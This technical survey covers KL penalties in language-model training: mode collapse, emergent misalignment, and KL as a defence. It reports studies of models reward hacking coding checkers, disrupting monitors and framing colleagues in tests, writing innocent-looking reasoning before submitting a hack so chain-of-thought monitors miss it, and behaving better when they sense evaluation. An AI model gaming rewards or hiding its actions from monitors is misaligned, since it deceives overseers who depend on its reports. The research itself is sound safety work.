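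Developers can compute the reward that corrects the reference completely if they know exactly how often each answer should appear, but nobody knows this for most open-ended questions. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the reward as $\beta \log(p/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $p$ is the desired distribution. *MaD-RL* (2026) also trains towards a known distribution, but estimates the policy's current frequencies by counting its sampled answers.

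### Why variety disappears

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a model's output concentrates on one kind of answer, because the optimal policy gives every answer some probability. But that probability can be negligible. If two answers are equally likely under the reference and one has a reward advantage of 0.1, then at $\beta$ = 0.001 the optimal policy makes it more than $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other.

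*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation and the log-odds identity to argue that the policy that maximises the objective often lacks diversity. The paper counts a policy as diverse only if it gives every high-reward answer a high probability. An optimal policy can fail this test because small differences in reward became enormous differences in probability, or because the reference already favoured one of several equally good answers.

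They checked the identity in a simulation with 100 possible answers, two of them good. The first good answer had a reward of 0.75 and the second a reward of 1, but the first was about 6.7 times as probable under the reference. The identity predicts that the optimal policy switches from favouring the first to the second when $\beta$ falls below 0.132. The trained policy favoured the first at $\beta = 0.15$ and the second at $\beta = 0.10$.

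They then asked the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which was the more likely answer from the start.

The optimum alone doesn't explain this result, because with equal rewards it keeps the reference's proportions and drops a number only if the reference hardly ever gave it. The likelier cause is that a small $\beta$ barely penalises departures from those proportions. A policy $\pi$ falls short of the objective's maximum by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is the optimum. If the optimum gives 1 in 70% of answers, a policy that always gives 1 loses only about 0.0004 at $\beta$ = 0.001. Random variation in the sampled answers can easily outweigh a loss this small, and once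 the policy stops giving 2, training has no samples of 2 from which to restore it.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to the reward term and describes the KL penalty as a counterweight that developers must tune carefully. It proposes dividing each answer's reward by the policy's probability of giving that answer. A rare answer then gets a larger reward when it appears, which offsets its rarity. The policy moves towards giving answers in proportion to their original rewards, so two equally good answers would appear equally often.

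### Raising the reward of rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), follows from the identity. Among the sampled answers whose reward reaches a threshold, it picks the one most probable under the reference as the anchor, $z$. It then replaces the reward of each answer $y$ above the threshold with

$$r(x,z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

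and leaves other rewards alone. In the 90:10 example with equal rewards of 1 and $\beta$ = 0.02, B's reward becomes 1.044 and the optimum is an even split. On the task of picking 1 or 2, many runs with MARA gave the two numbers almost equally often and still used the right format.

The results for open-ended chat were less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 with one reward model, then scored its answers to creative prompts with another. They added MARA to the RLOO algorithm.

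| Training | Score from second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the forward version shows a noticeable gain. Semantic diversity, or how much the answers differ in meaning, stayed below the untrained model's level. In drug design, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method, but measures of structural diversity hardly changed.

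MARA also gives up some protection against errors in the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that, with a reverse KL penalty, MARA is equivalent to replacing each high-scoring answer's reference probability with the anchor's when computing the penalty. Suppose the reference gives a good answer 10% of the time and an exploit once in a million attempts, and the reward model scores both above the threshold. MARA raises the exploit's reward enough that the optimal policy gives both equally often. Training would still have to sample the exploit first, but the penalty would no longer discourage it for being rare under the reference.

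### Forward and reverse penalties

Many researchers blame the direction of the divergence for lost diversity. They call forward KL mass-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, because reverse KL barely penalises a policy for dropping answers. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that RLVR often improves a model's first attempt but lowers the chance that at least one of several attempts is right. It argues that a better choice of divergence can produce more diverse reasoning models.

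GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the usual intuition comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. A single bell curve fitted to two peaks will sit on one peak under reverse KL and stretch over both under forward KL. A policy flexible enough to represent both peaks can match them under either form of KL. The result then depends on the target distribution, which can be lopsided under a forward penalty too. When rewards are equal, a forward penalty also leaves the 90:10 split unchanged, so it is no better than a reverse penalty at correcting the reference's faults.

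The direction of the KL penalty still affects how quickly variety disappears when rewards differ. In the example where B earns 0.1 more, A keeps 18% of the probability at $\beta$ = 0.02 under the forward penalty and 6% under the reverse. At $\beta$ = 0.001, A keeps 0.9% under the forward penalty and practically nothing under the reverse. According to the 2025 paper, coverage depends primarily on the strength of the penalty, the rewards and the reference. The abstract of the 2026 conference version is more careful and lists the type of regulariser among the factors that determine the target.

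Reinforcement learning implicitly minimises the reverse KL between the policy and its target. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that this leads the policy to neglect parts of the target. An analysis of the optimum can't refute their argument, because real training stops short of the optimum. The runs that ended up giving a single number are consistent with their view. But this intuition about reverse KL is unreliable for forgetting. As Lambert notes, it would lead us to expect less forgetting from supervised fine-tuning than from reinforcement learning.

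Direct comparisons of forward and reverse KL penalties disagree. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports better mathematics results with reverse KL, probably because forward KL kept the answers more varied than was useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports much better results with forward KL, but it measured the divergence from a modified copy of the current policy, where a loose constraint is an advantage. When the task was to pick 1 or 2, GX-Chen and colleagues found that neither penalty preserved diversity without MARA.

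Switching to a forward penalty would also weaken the restraint on new behaviour. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) simulates a reference that follows a bell curve and a policy that moves 5% of its outputs to a new peak. The forward KL rises by about 0.05 nats however far away the peak is. The reverse KL rises by about 0.70 nats when the peak is six standard deviations away, and the increase grows roughly with the square of the distance.

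## Misaligned behaviour learned despite the penalty

The KL penalty charges the same price whether the reward pulls the policy towards something good or something bad. The coding error that left OpenAI's story-writing model producing nothing but sexually explicit text is the plainest case. Ziegler and colleagues report that the bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty, yet training still held the model near natural language. At first sight those two statements conflict. If both terms of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ had simply changed sign, the policy would have gained reward by moving away from the reference model, and its text would have fallen apart. The outcome fits a different net objective:

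$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

A bug could produce this by flipping the sign of the penalty inside the reward and then flipping the sign of the whole reward, which would reverse the score but leave the penalty with its original sign. This is a reconstruction, because Ziegler and colleagues don't print the faulty formula. It would also explain their remark that flipping the reward usually gives incoherent text, since the reward they trained on already included the penalty and flipping it would reverse the penalty too.

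The optimum of this objective is the reference distribution tilted by $\exp(-r/\beta)$, and the penalty kept the model close to the reference just as it would have with the intended reward. Checking the samples for fluency or measuring the divergence would not have revealed the fault. The people rating the samples could have noticed it, and Ziegler and colleagues suggest giving them a way to stop training, like the cord any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull to stop production.

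### From a narrow task to general misbehaviour

That model misbehaved on the kind of prompt it was trained on, but training on one narrow task can also change how a model answers unrelated questions. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, recount how Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025. Betley's group fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, to answer coding requests with code that contained hidden vulnerabilities. When asked about other subjects, the models then sometimes suggested self-harm or expressed racist and sexist views, which the group called emergent misalignment. Other researchers have since produced it by training on harmless reward hacks and even on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and in models as small as half a billion parameters.

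The penalty covers only the training prompts, so it can't distinguish a policy that writes insecure code but behaves normally elsewhere from one that writes the same code and is hostile everywhere. Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that training tends to find the generally hostile policy because it requires a smaller change to the weights and is more stable than a policy misaligned on only one task.

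In reinforcement learning, the narrow task can be reward hacking, which is earning reward by exploiting a fault in how training computes it. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to hack in the company's production coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute to find out whether the effect was general. They used open models and tools, without access to Claude's weights or the details of Anthropic's training setup, and varied the KL coefficient across runs.

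### An open replication

Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. The models worked on programming-contest problems in a sandbox whose answer checker had three deliberate weaknesses. The researchers removed problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one try, which left few chances to earn the reward honestly. The instructions described the weaknesses and told the model not to exploit them. Passing the tests earned 4 points, and laying out the reasoning in the right format earned 1.

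Training used the method from *DAPO*, with a KL term added back at a coefficient of 0, 0.005 or 0.02. Each of the four models learned to hack with most of these coefficients. In a wider sweep that also included 0.1, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo learned to hack faster and more consistently with smaller coefficients. The penalty therefore hindered hacking but didn't reliably prevent it.

The size of the reward helps explain this. Passing the tests earned 4 points, so at a coefficient of 0.02, a policy would have to be 200 nats from the reference before the penalty cancelled that reward. This figure is rough because the algorithm rescales rewards within each group of answers, but in the later runs at this coefficient, the penalty made up just 2% to 3% of the loss.

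The researchers tested for emergent misalignment using six tests adapted from Anthropic's study and averaged the results into one score. They found that the original grading sometimes counted confusion or gibberish as malice, so they used a stricter judge that counted only clear ill intent. The table shows the prompted runs with the most striking examples of misaligned behaviour, along with the two tests that provided most of the signal.

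| Model | β | Average score | Monitor disruption | Frame colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | 0 | 4.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B | 0.02 | 4.3% | 2% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0 | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 32B | 0 | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |

The two Olmo 7B rows differ only in the penalty, and their scores are almost the same. Golechha and colleagues saw signs of more misalignment without a penalty in other sweeps, so the evidence on the penalty's direct effect is mixed. GPT-OSS 120B learned to hack but showed hardly any increase in misalignment. The comparison with models that never hacked is also imperfect. Those control runs used a KL coefficient of 0.02, so any difference between them and a hacking run with a coefficient of zero could come from the hacking, the missing penalty, or both.

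In a second setting, the models learned about the weaknesses from about 70,000 synthetic articles and blog posts rather than the prompt. All these runs used a KL coefficient of zero. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The average misalignment score reached 12.8% in one Olmo 7B run, and that run scored 65% on the frame-colleague test. However, in two of the four models the score had already risen after training on the articles, before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues did not see this rise in their models.

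Misalignment therefore appeared inconsistently, and no coefficient clearly removed it. The low scores may be partly due to the models and the tests. When the researchers fine-tuned the larger Olmo on insecure code, as in the original work on emergent misalignment, its score rose by only about 4 points. In a small experiment, prompts that mentioned an evaluation lowered the misalignment score, which suggests that a model might behave better when it can tell it is being tested.

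### Reasoning that leaves out the hack

The coefficient had a clearer effect on what the models wrote before answering. In a June 2026 follow-up, Golechha and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo with three random seeds, changing only the penalty. With a coefficient of 0.02, the model often reasoned as if it were trying to solve the problem and then submitted a hack. They call this unfaithful reasoning, because the text doesn't match what the model does. Without the penalty, the model's reasoning usually mentioned the hack. Qwen-2.5-32B's reasoning was often unfaithful without the penalty and almost always unfaithful with it.

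Developers read a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and they can easily catch a model that hacks openly. But a monitor that reads only the reasoning can miss a hack if the model writes an innocent attempt first.

Golechha and colleagues propose that the penalty acts as a hidden reward on the reasoning. Nobody scored the reasoning for its content, but the penalty covers every token, so the policy also gains by reasoning in the way the reference would. If $c$ is the reasoning and $o$ the code that follows it, the log-ratio splits into two parts:

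$$\log \frac{\pi(c, o \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c, o \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi(c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c \mid x)} + \log \frac{\pi(o \mid x, c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o \mid x, c)}$$

When a model plans the hack in writing, most of the penalty comes from the first part, since the reference model seldom writes such plans. When a model hacks without mentioning it, most of the penalty comes from the second part, because its code doesn't follow from its reasoning. A commenter on the post pointed out that the unmentioned hack is penalised less overall if the mismatch adds less to the penalty than writing the plan would.

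The table gives made-up probabilities for the reference model.

| Kind of hack | Reasoning | Code, given the reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned in writing | 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 9 in 100,000 |
| Unmentioned | nearly always | 1 in 1,000 | 100 in 100,000 |

Both kinds earn the same reward, so at the optimum they keep the odds they had under the reference, and 92% of hacks go unmentioned whatever the value of β. If the reference hacked after innocent reasoning only once in 100,000 attempts, 90% of hacks would instead come with a written plan. The mechanism thus depends on hacks without a written plan being more likely under the reference than hacks with one. Consistent with this account, the measured divergence on reasoning tokens was much lower in runs with unfaithful reasoning than in a run that also rewarded faithfulness.

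If the account were complete, removing the penalty from the reasoning and keeping it on the code would make the model hack openly. In the example, a policy that always hacks without a plan would be 6.9 nats from the reference on the code, while one that always plans first would be only 0.1 nats away. In the experiment, penalising only the output roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. The commenter noted that the simple account doesn't explain the unfaithful reasoning that remained. One possible reason is that training can only reinforce a written plan if the policy samples one, and a policy that already hacks successfully without planning has little reward left to gain.

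Golechha and colleagues argue that the penalty is equivalent, on average, to an extra reward for each token. This is true of a reverse KL penalty with the correct gradient, but may not be true of theirs. They describe it as the kind used in GRPO, which usually means $k_3$ in the loss, and that has a different gradient. Such a penalty would still pull the reasoning towards the reference model's style, though not with the same force.

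The effect also requires a hack that the model can find without writing out its reasoning. If the model has to reason in writing to find the hack, the reward favours reasoning that describes it and can overpower the penalty. The researchers therefore gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini several environments with known exploits and had them answer without reasoning. The models could almost always identify the exploit, but the test did not measure how often they would use it.

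Penalising unfaithful reasoning directly worked better than limiting the KL penalty to the output. The researchers subtracted half a point whenever a language model judged the reasoning unfaithful, while a successful hack earned 4 points, and the reasoning became faithful. They are wary of recommending this because a model trained against a judge may learn to produce reasoning that the judge accepts but that still hides something.

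Misalignment on other tests was markedly higher in the runs with faithful reasoning. One of these runs kept the KL penalty and rewarded faithfulness, so the absence of the penalty can't be the only cause. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons openly about hacking may absorb the misbehaviour more deeply, whereas one that hacks without comment may have memorised a trick. If so, lower misalignment under a KL penalty may be a side effect of reasoning that is harder to monitor. Distance from the reference model could still play some part, since the run that rewarded faithfulness moved further from it in its reasoning.

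Golechha and colleagues are unsure how much their findings matter for commercial models. Their three hacks were easy and worked on every problem, and leading models may already reason more faithfully. They still argue that a company claiming not to train on its models' reasoning should say whether its training includes a KL penalty or any other hidden reward on that text. Distillation from a teacher on the model's own samples, as in the last stage of GLM-5's training, can put similar pressure on the reasoning.

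### The penalty as a defence

A stronger penalty can suppress emergent misalignment, at least in supervised fine-tuning. Kaczér and colleagues looked for defences that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. One was a KL penalty towards the original model, added to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The researchers computed the KL divergence only on the fine-tuning examples. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security, and asked the resulting model 24 open-ended questions on general subjects. For comparison, they tried adding ordinary requests to the training data, with answers sampled from the original model.

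The table shows their results averaged over the four datasets. The third column shows how well the model learned the narrow behaviour in the data. An answer had to be reasonably coherent to count as misaligned.

| Defence | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, trained subject | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% | 6.5% |
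| KL penalty, λ = 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% | 3.7% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% | 1.2% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.3 | 0.04% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Original model's answers, 5% extra data | 2.4% | 37.2% | 12.9% |
| Original model's answers, 50% extra data | 0.5% | 37.0% | 13.3% |

At λ = 0.1, the penalty cut general misalignment by about 90% and the narrow behaviour by nearly half. At λ = 0.03, it cut general misalignment by more than 40% and hardly changed the narrow behaviour. So a penalty computed only on the training examples can reduce misalignment on other prompts more than it reduces the narrow behaviour. This is probably because fine-tuning without a penalty changes the model more than the task requires, and the excess change causes much of the harm on other prompts. The sharp fall in incoherent answers is consistent with this explanation.

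The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gave similar results. After training on the legal data, 40.8% of its general answers were misaligned without a KL penalty and 5.8% with one. All these figures come from single runs. A penalty on the distance between the two models' internal activations had almost no effect on the 7-billion-parameter model at any strength the researchers tried.

Kaczér and colleagues also checked whether the penalty prevents a model from learning harmless tasks. One was an invented form of algebra in which the symbols change meaning, so that 4 + 2 equals 8 when plus and times are swapped. They also tested questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics with GRPO. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its last column shows the results with a penalty coefficient of 0.1.

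| Task | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary algebra | 40.8 | 37.0 | 48.2 |
| Plus and times swapped | 0.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| Minus and division swapped too | 1.0 | 34.3 | 1.0 |
| All four symbols reassigned in a cycle | 0.0 | 37.7 | 0.0 |
| Questions in Faroese | 0.0 | 41.6 | 44.6 |
| School mathematics, GRPO | 66.3 | 90.7 | 87.7 |

The model learned nothing of the altered algebra under the penalty. We would expect the penalty to hinder learning here, because the original model almost never gives the new right answer to 4 + 2, but the total failure is surprising. If the original model gives a token one time in a million, the loss above at λ = 0.1 is lowest when the trained model gives it about 68% of the time. The formula therefore predicts partial learning, and something else, such as a short training run, may have contributed to the zeros.

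Faroese was as new to the model as the altered algebra, but the penalty did no harm there. Learning to read an unfamiliar language mostly adds to what a model can do, while the altered algebra contradicts an established habit. In the mathematics runs, a coefficient of 0.1 lowered accuracy by 3 points, and a coefficient of 1.0 left the model at 61.3%, below its accuracy before training.

Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues also suppressed emergent misalignment with a KL penalty, but that the misalignment came back after a little further training without the penalty.

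### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A model can learn misaligned behaviour even from data that looks harmless. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait by training on text the teacher wrote that is unrelated to the trait. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, instructed a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be malicious and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any visible trace of the instruction, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on up to 10,000 of these sequences. This student gave no misaligned answers to a set of open questions before training, but 29.6% of its valid answers were misaligned afterwards.

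The numbers carry the trait because the malicious instruction slightly changes how likely the teacher is to write each number. Liu and colleagues measure this change by comparing a sequence's probability under the malicious instruction with its probability under neutral ones. They prove that the average difference in log-probability, over the teacher's own sequences, equals the average KL divergence between the teacher's distributions under the two kinds of instruction, so it is positive whenever the malicious instruction changes the distribution at all. A student that fits the sequences closely enough also learns these slight changes in probability, and the effects can add up over many updates.

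They then added a KL penalty at several strengths. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Training | Misaligned answers | Accuracy on the number task |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% |
| KL penalty, λ = 1 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| KL penalty, λ = 1.5 | 13.6% | 93.4% |
| KL penalty, λ = 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| KL penalty, λ = 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% |
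| Targeted penalty | 6.5% | 99.9% |

Stronger KL penalties suppressed the trait, but the student lost up to 12.3 points of accuracy on the task it was supposed to learn. In each sequence, the five most revealing tokens accounted for about 71% of the total difference between malicious and neutral writing. An ordinary KL penalty applies to all tokens alike, so it also restricts what the student learns from the other tokens, which would explain the lost accuracy.

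The targeted penalty in the last row uses different prompts. Liu and colleagues wrote a fixed set of questions with safe and malicious candidate answers. Every five updates, they computed the probability the student assigned to each answer and combined these probabilities into a single number that measured its movement towards the trait. The penalty applied only when that number left a narrow band around its starting value. This removed most of the misaligned answers without reducing accuracy, though the results varied considerably between runs.

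A developer has to know which trait to look for before using this method. Liu and colleagues tested how precise that knowledge must be in a milder case, where the teacher's hidden trait was a love of owls. The student named owls in 15.4% of its answers after ordinary training and 2.0% with the targeted penalty. When the researchers scrambled the animal labels on the questions, the penalty still reduced the rate to 2.6%. When they penalised movement in a random direction unrelated to owls, the rate fell only to 13.0%. This suggests that the penalty needs a roughly correct direction as well as suitable questions.

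### Which prompts the penalty must cover

Suppose a model learns to hack coding tests, and its rate of harmful answers to everyday questions rises from 0.1% to 20%. That rise requires a divergence of at least 0.88 nats on the everyday questions. If training uses only coding prompts, the penalty never includes this divergence. If one prompt in twenty were an everyday question, the divergence would add only 0.0009 to the average penalty at β = 0.02, compared with a reward of 4 points for passing the tests. But the model gets no reward for harmful answers to everyday questions, so even a weak penalty on those questions favours a policy that hacks the tests without becoming harmful elsewhere, as long as the model can learn one.

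The experiment with extra training data is the closest test of this idea. The extra data contained the original model's answers to ordinary prompts. Because supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL, training on these answers acted as a forward KL penalty on those prompts. With 5% extra data, general misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 18.8% to 2.4%, and the model still learned the narrow behaviour in full. The KL penalty on the fine-tuning examples achieved a similar reduction only when it also suppressed almost half of the narrow behaviour.

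Mixing in ordinary examples was less dependable in the larger model. With 5% extra data, 11.4% of the 32-billion-parameter model's general answers were misaligned after training on the medical data, compared with 2.5% under the KL penalty. These runs also don't show what would happen in reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues mixed ordinary examples into their GRPO training and found no loss of accuracy in mathematics, but they didn't measure emergent misalignment in those runs.

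The extra prompts also have to resemble the situations in which the misbehaviour would appear. In the AI Security Institute's prompted runs, the open-ended questions from the original work on emergent misalignment drew misaligned answers only about 1% to 2% of the time, while the rate reached 27% in the frame-colleague test. A penalty on ordinary conversation might barely change behaviour in that test. Some protection carries over between subjects. Elcock and colleagues halved the drift on safety questions with a penalty applied only to mathematics and code, but they needed a coefficient of 0.5, 25 times the largest value in the institute's main runs.

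Developers face the same choice within a single answer when they decide whether to penalise the reasoning. One reason to have a penalty is that it can keep the reasoning readable and close to the reference's style. In the hacking experiments, penalising the reasoning also encouraged the model to leave the hack out of it. Removing that part of the penalty made the reasoning more honest, but Golechha and colleagues warn that the text could then drift until people can no longer follow it.
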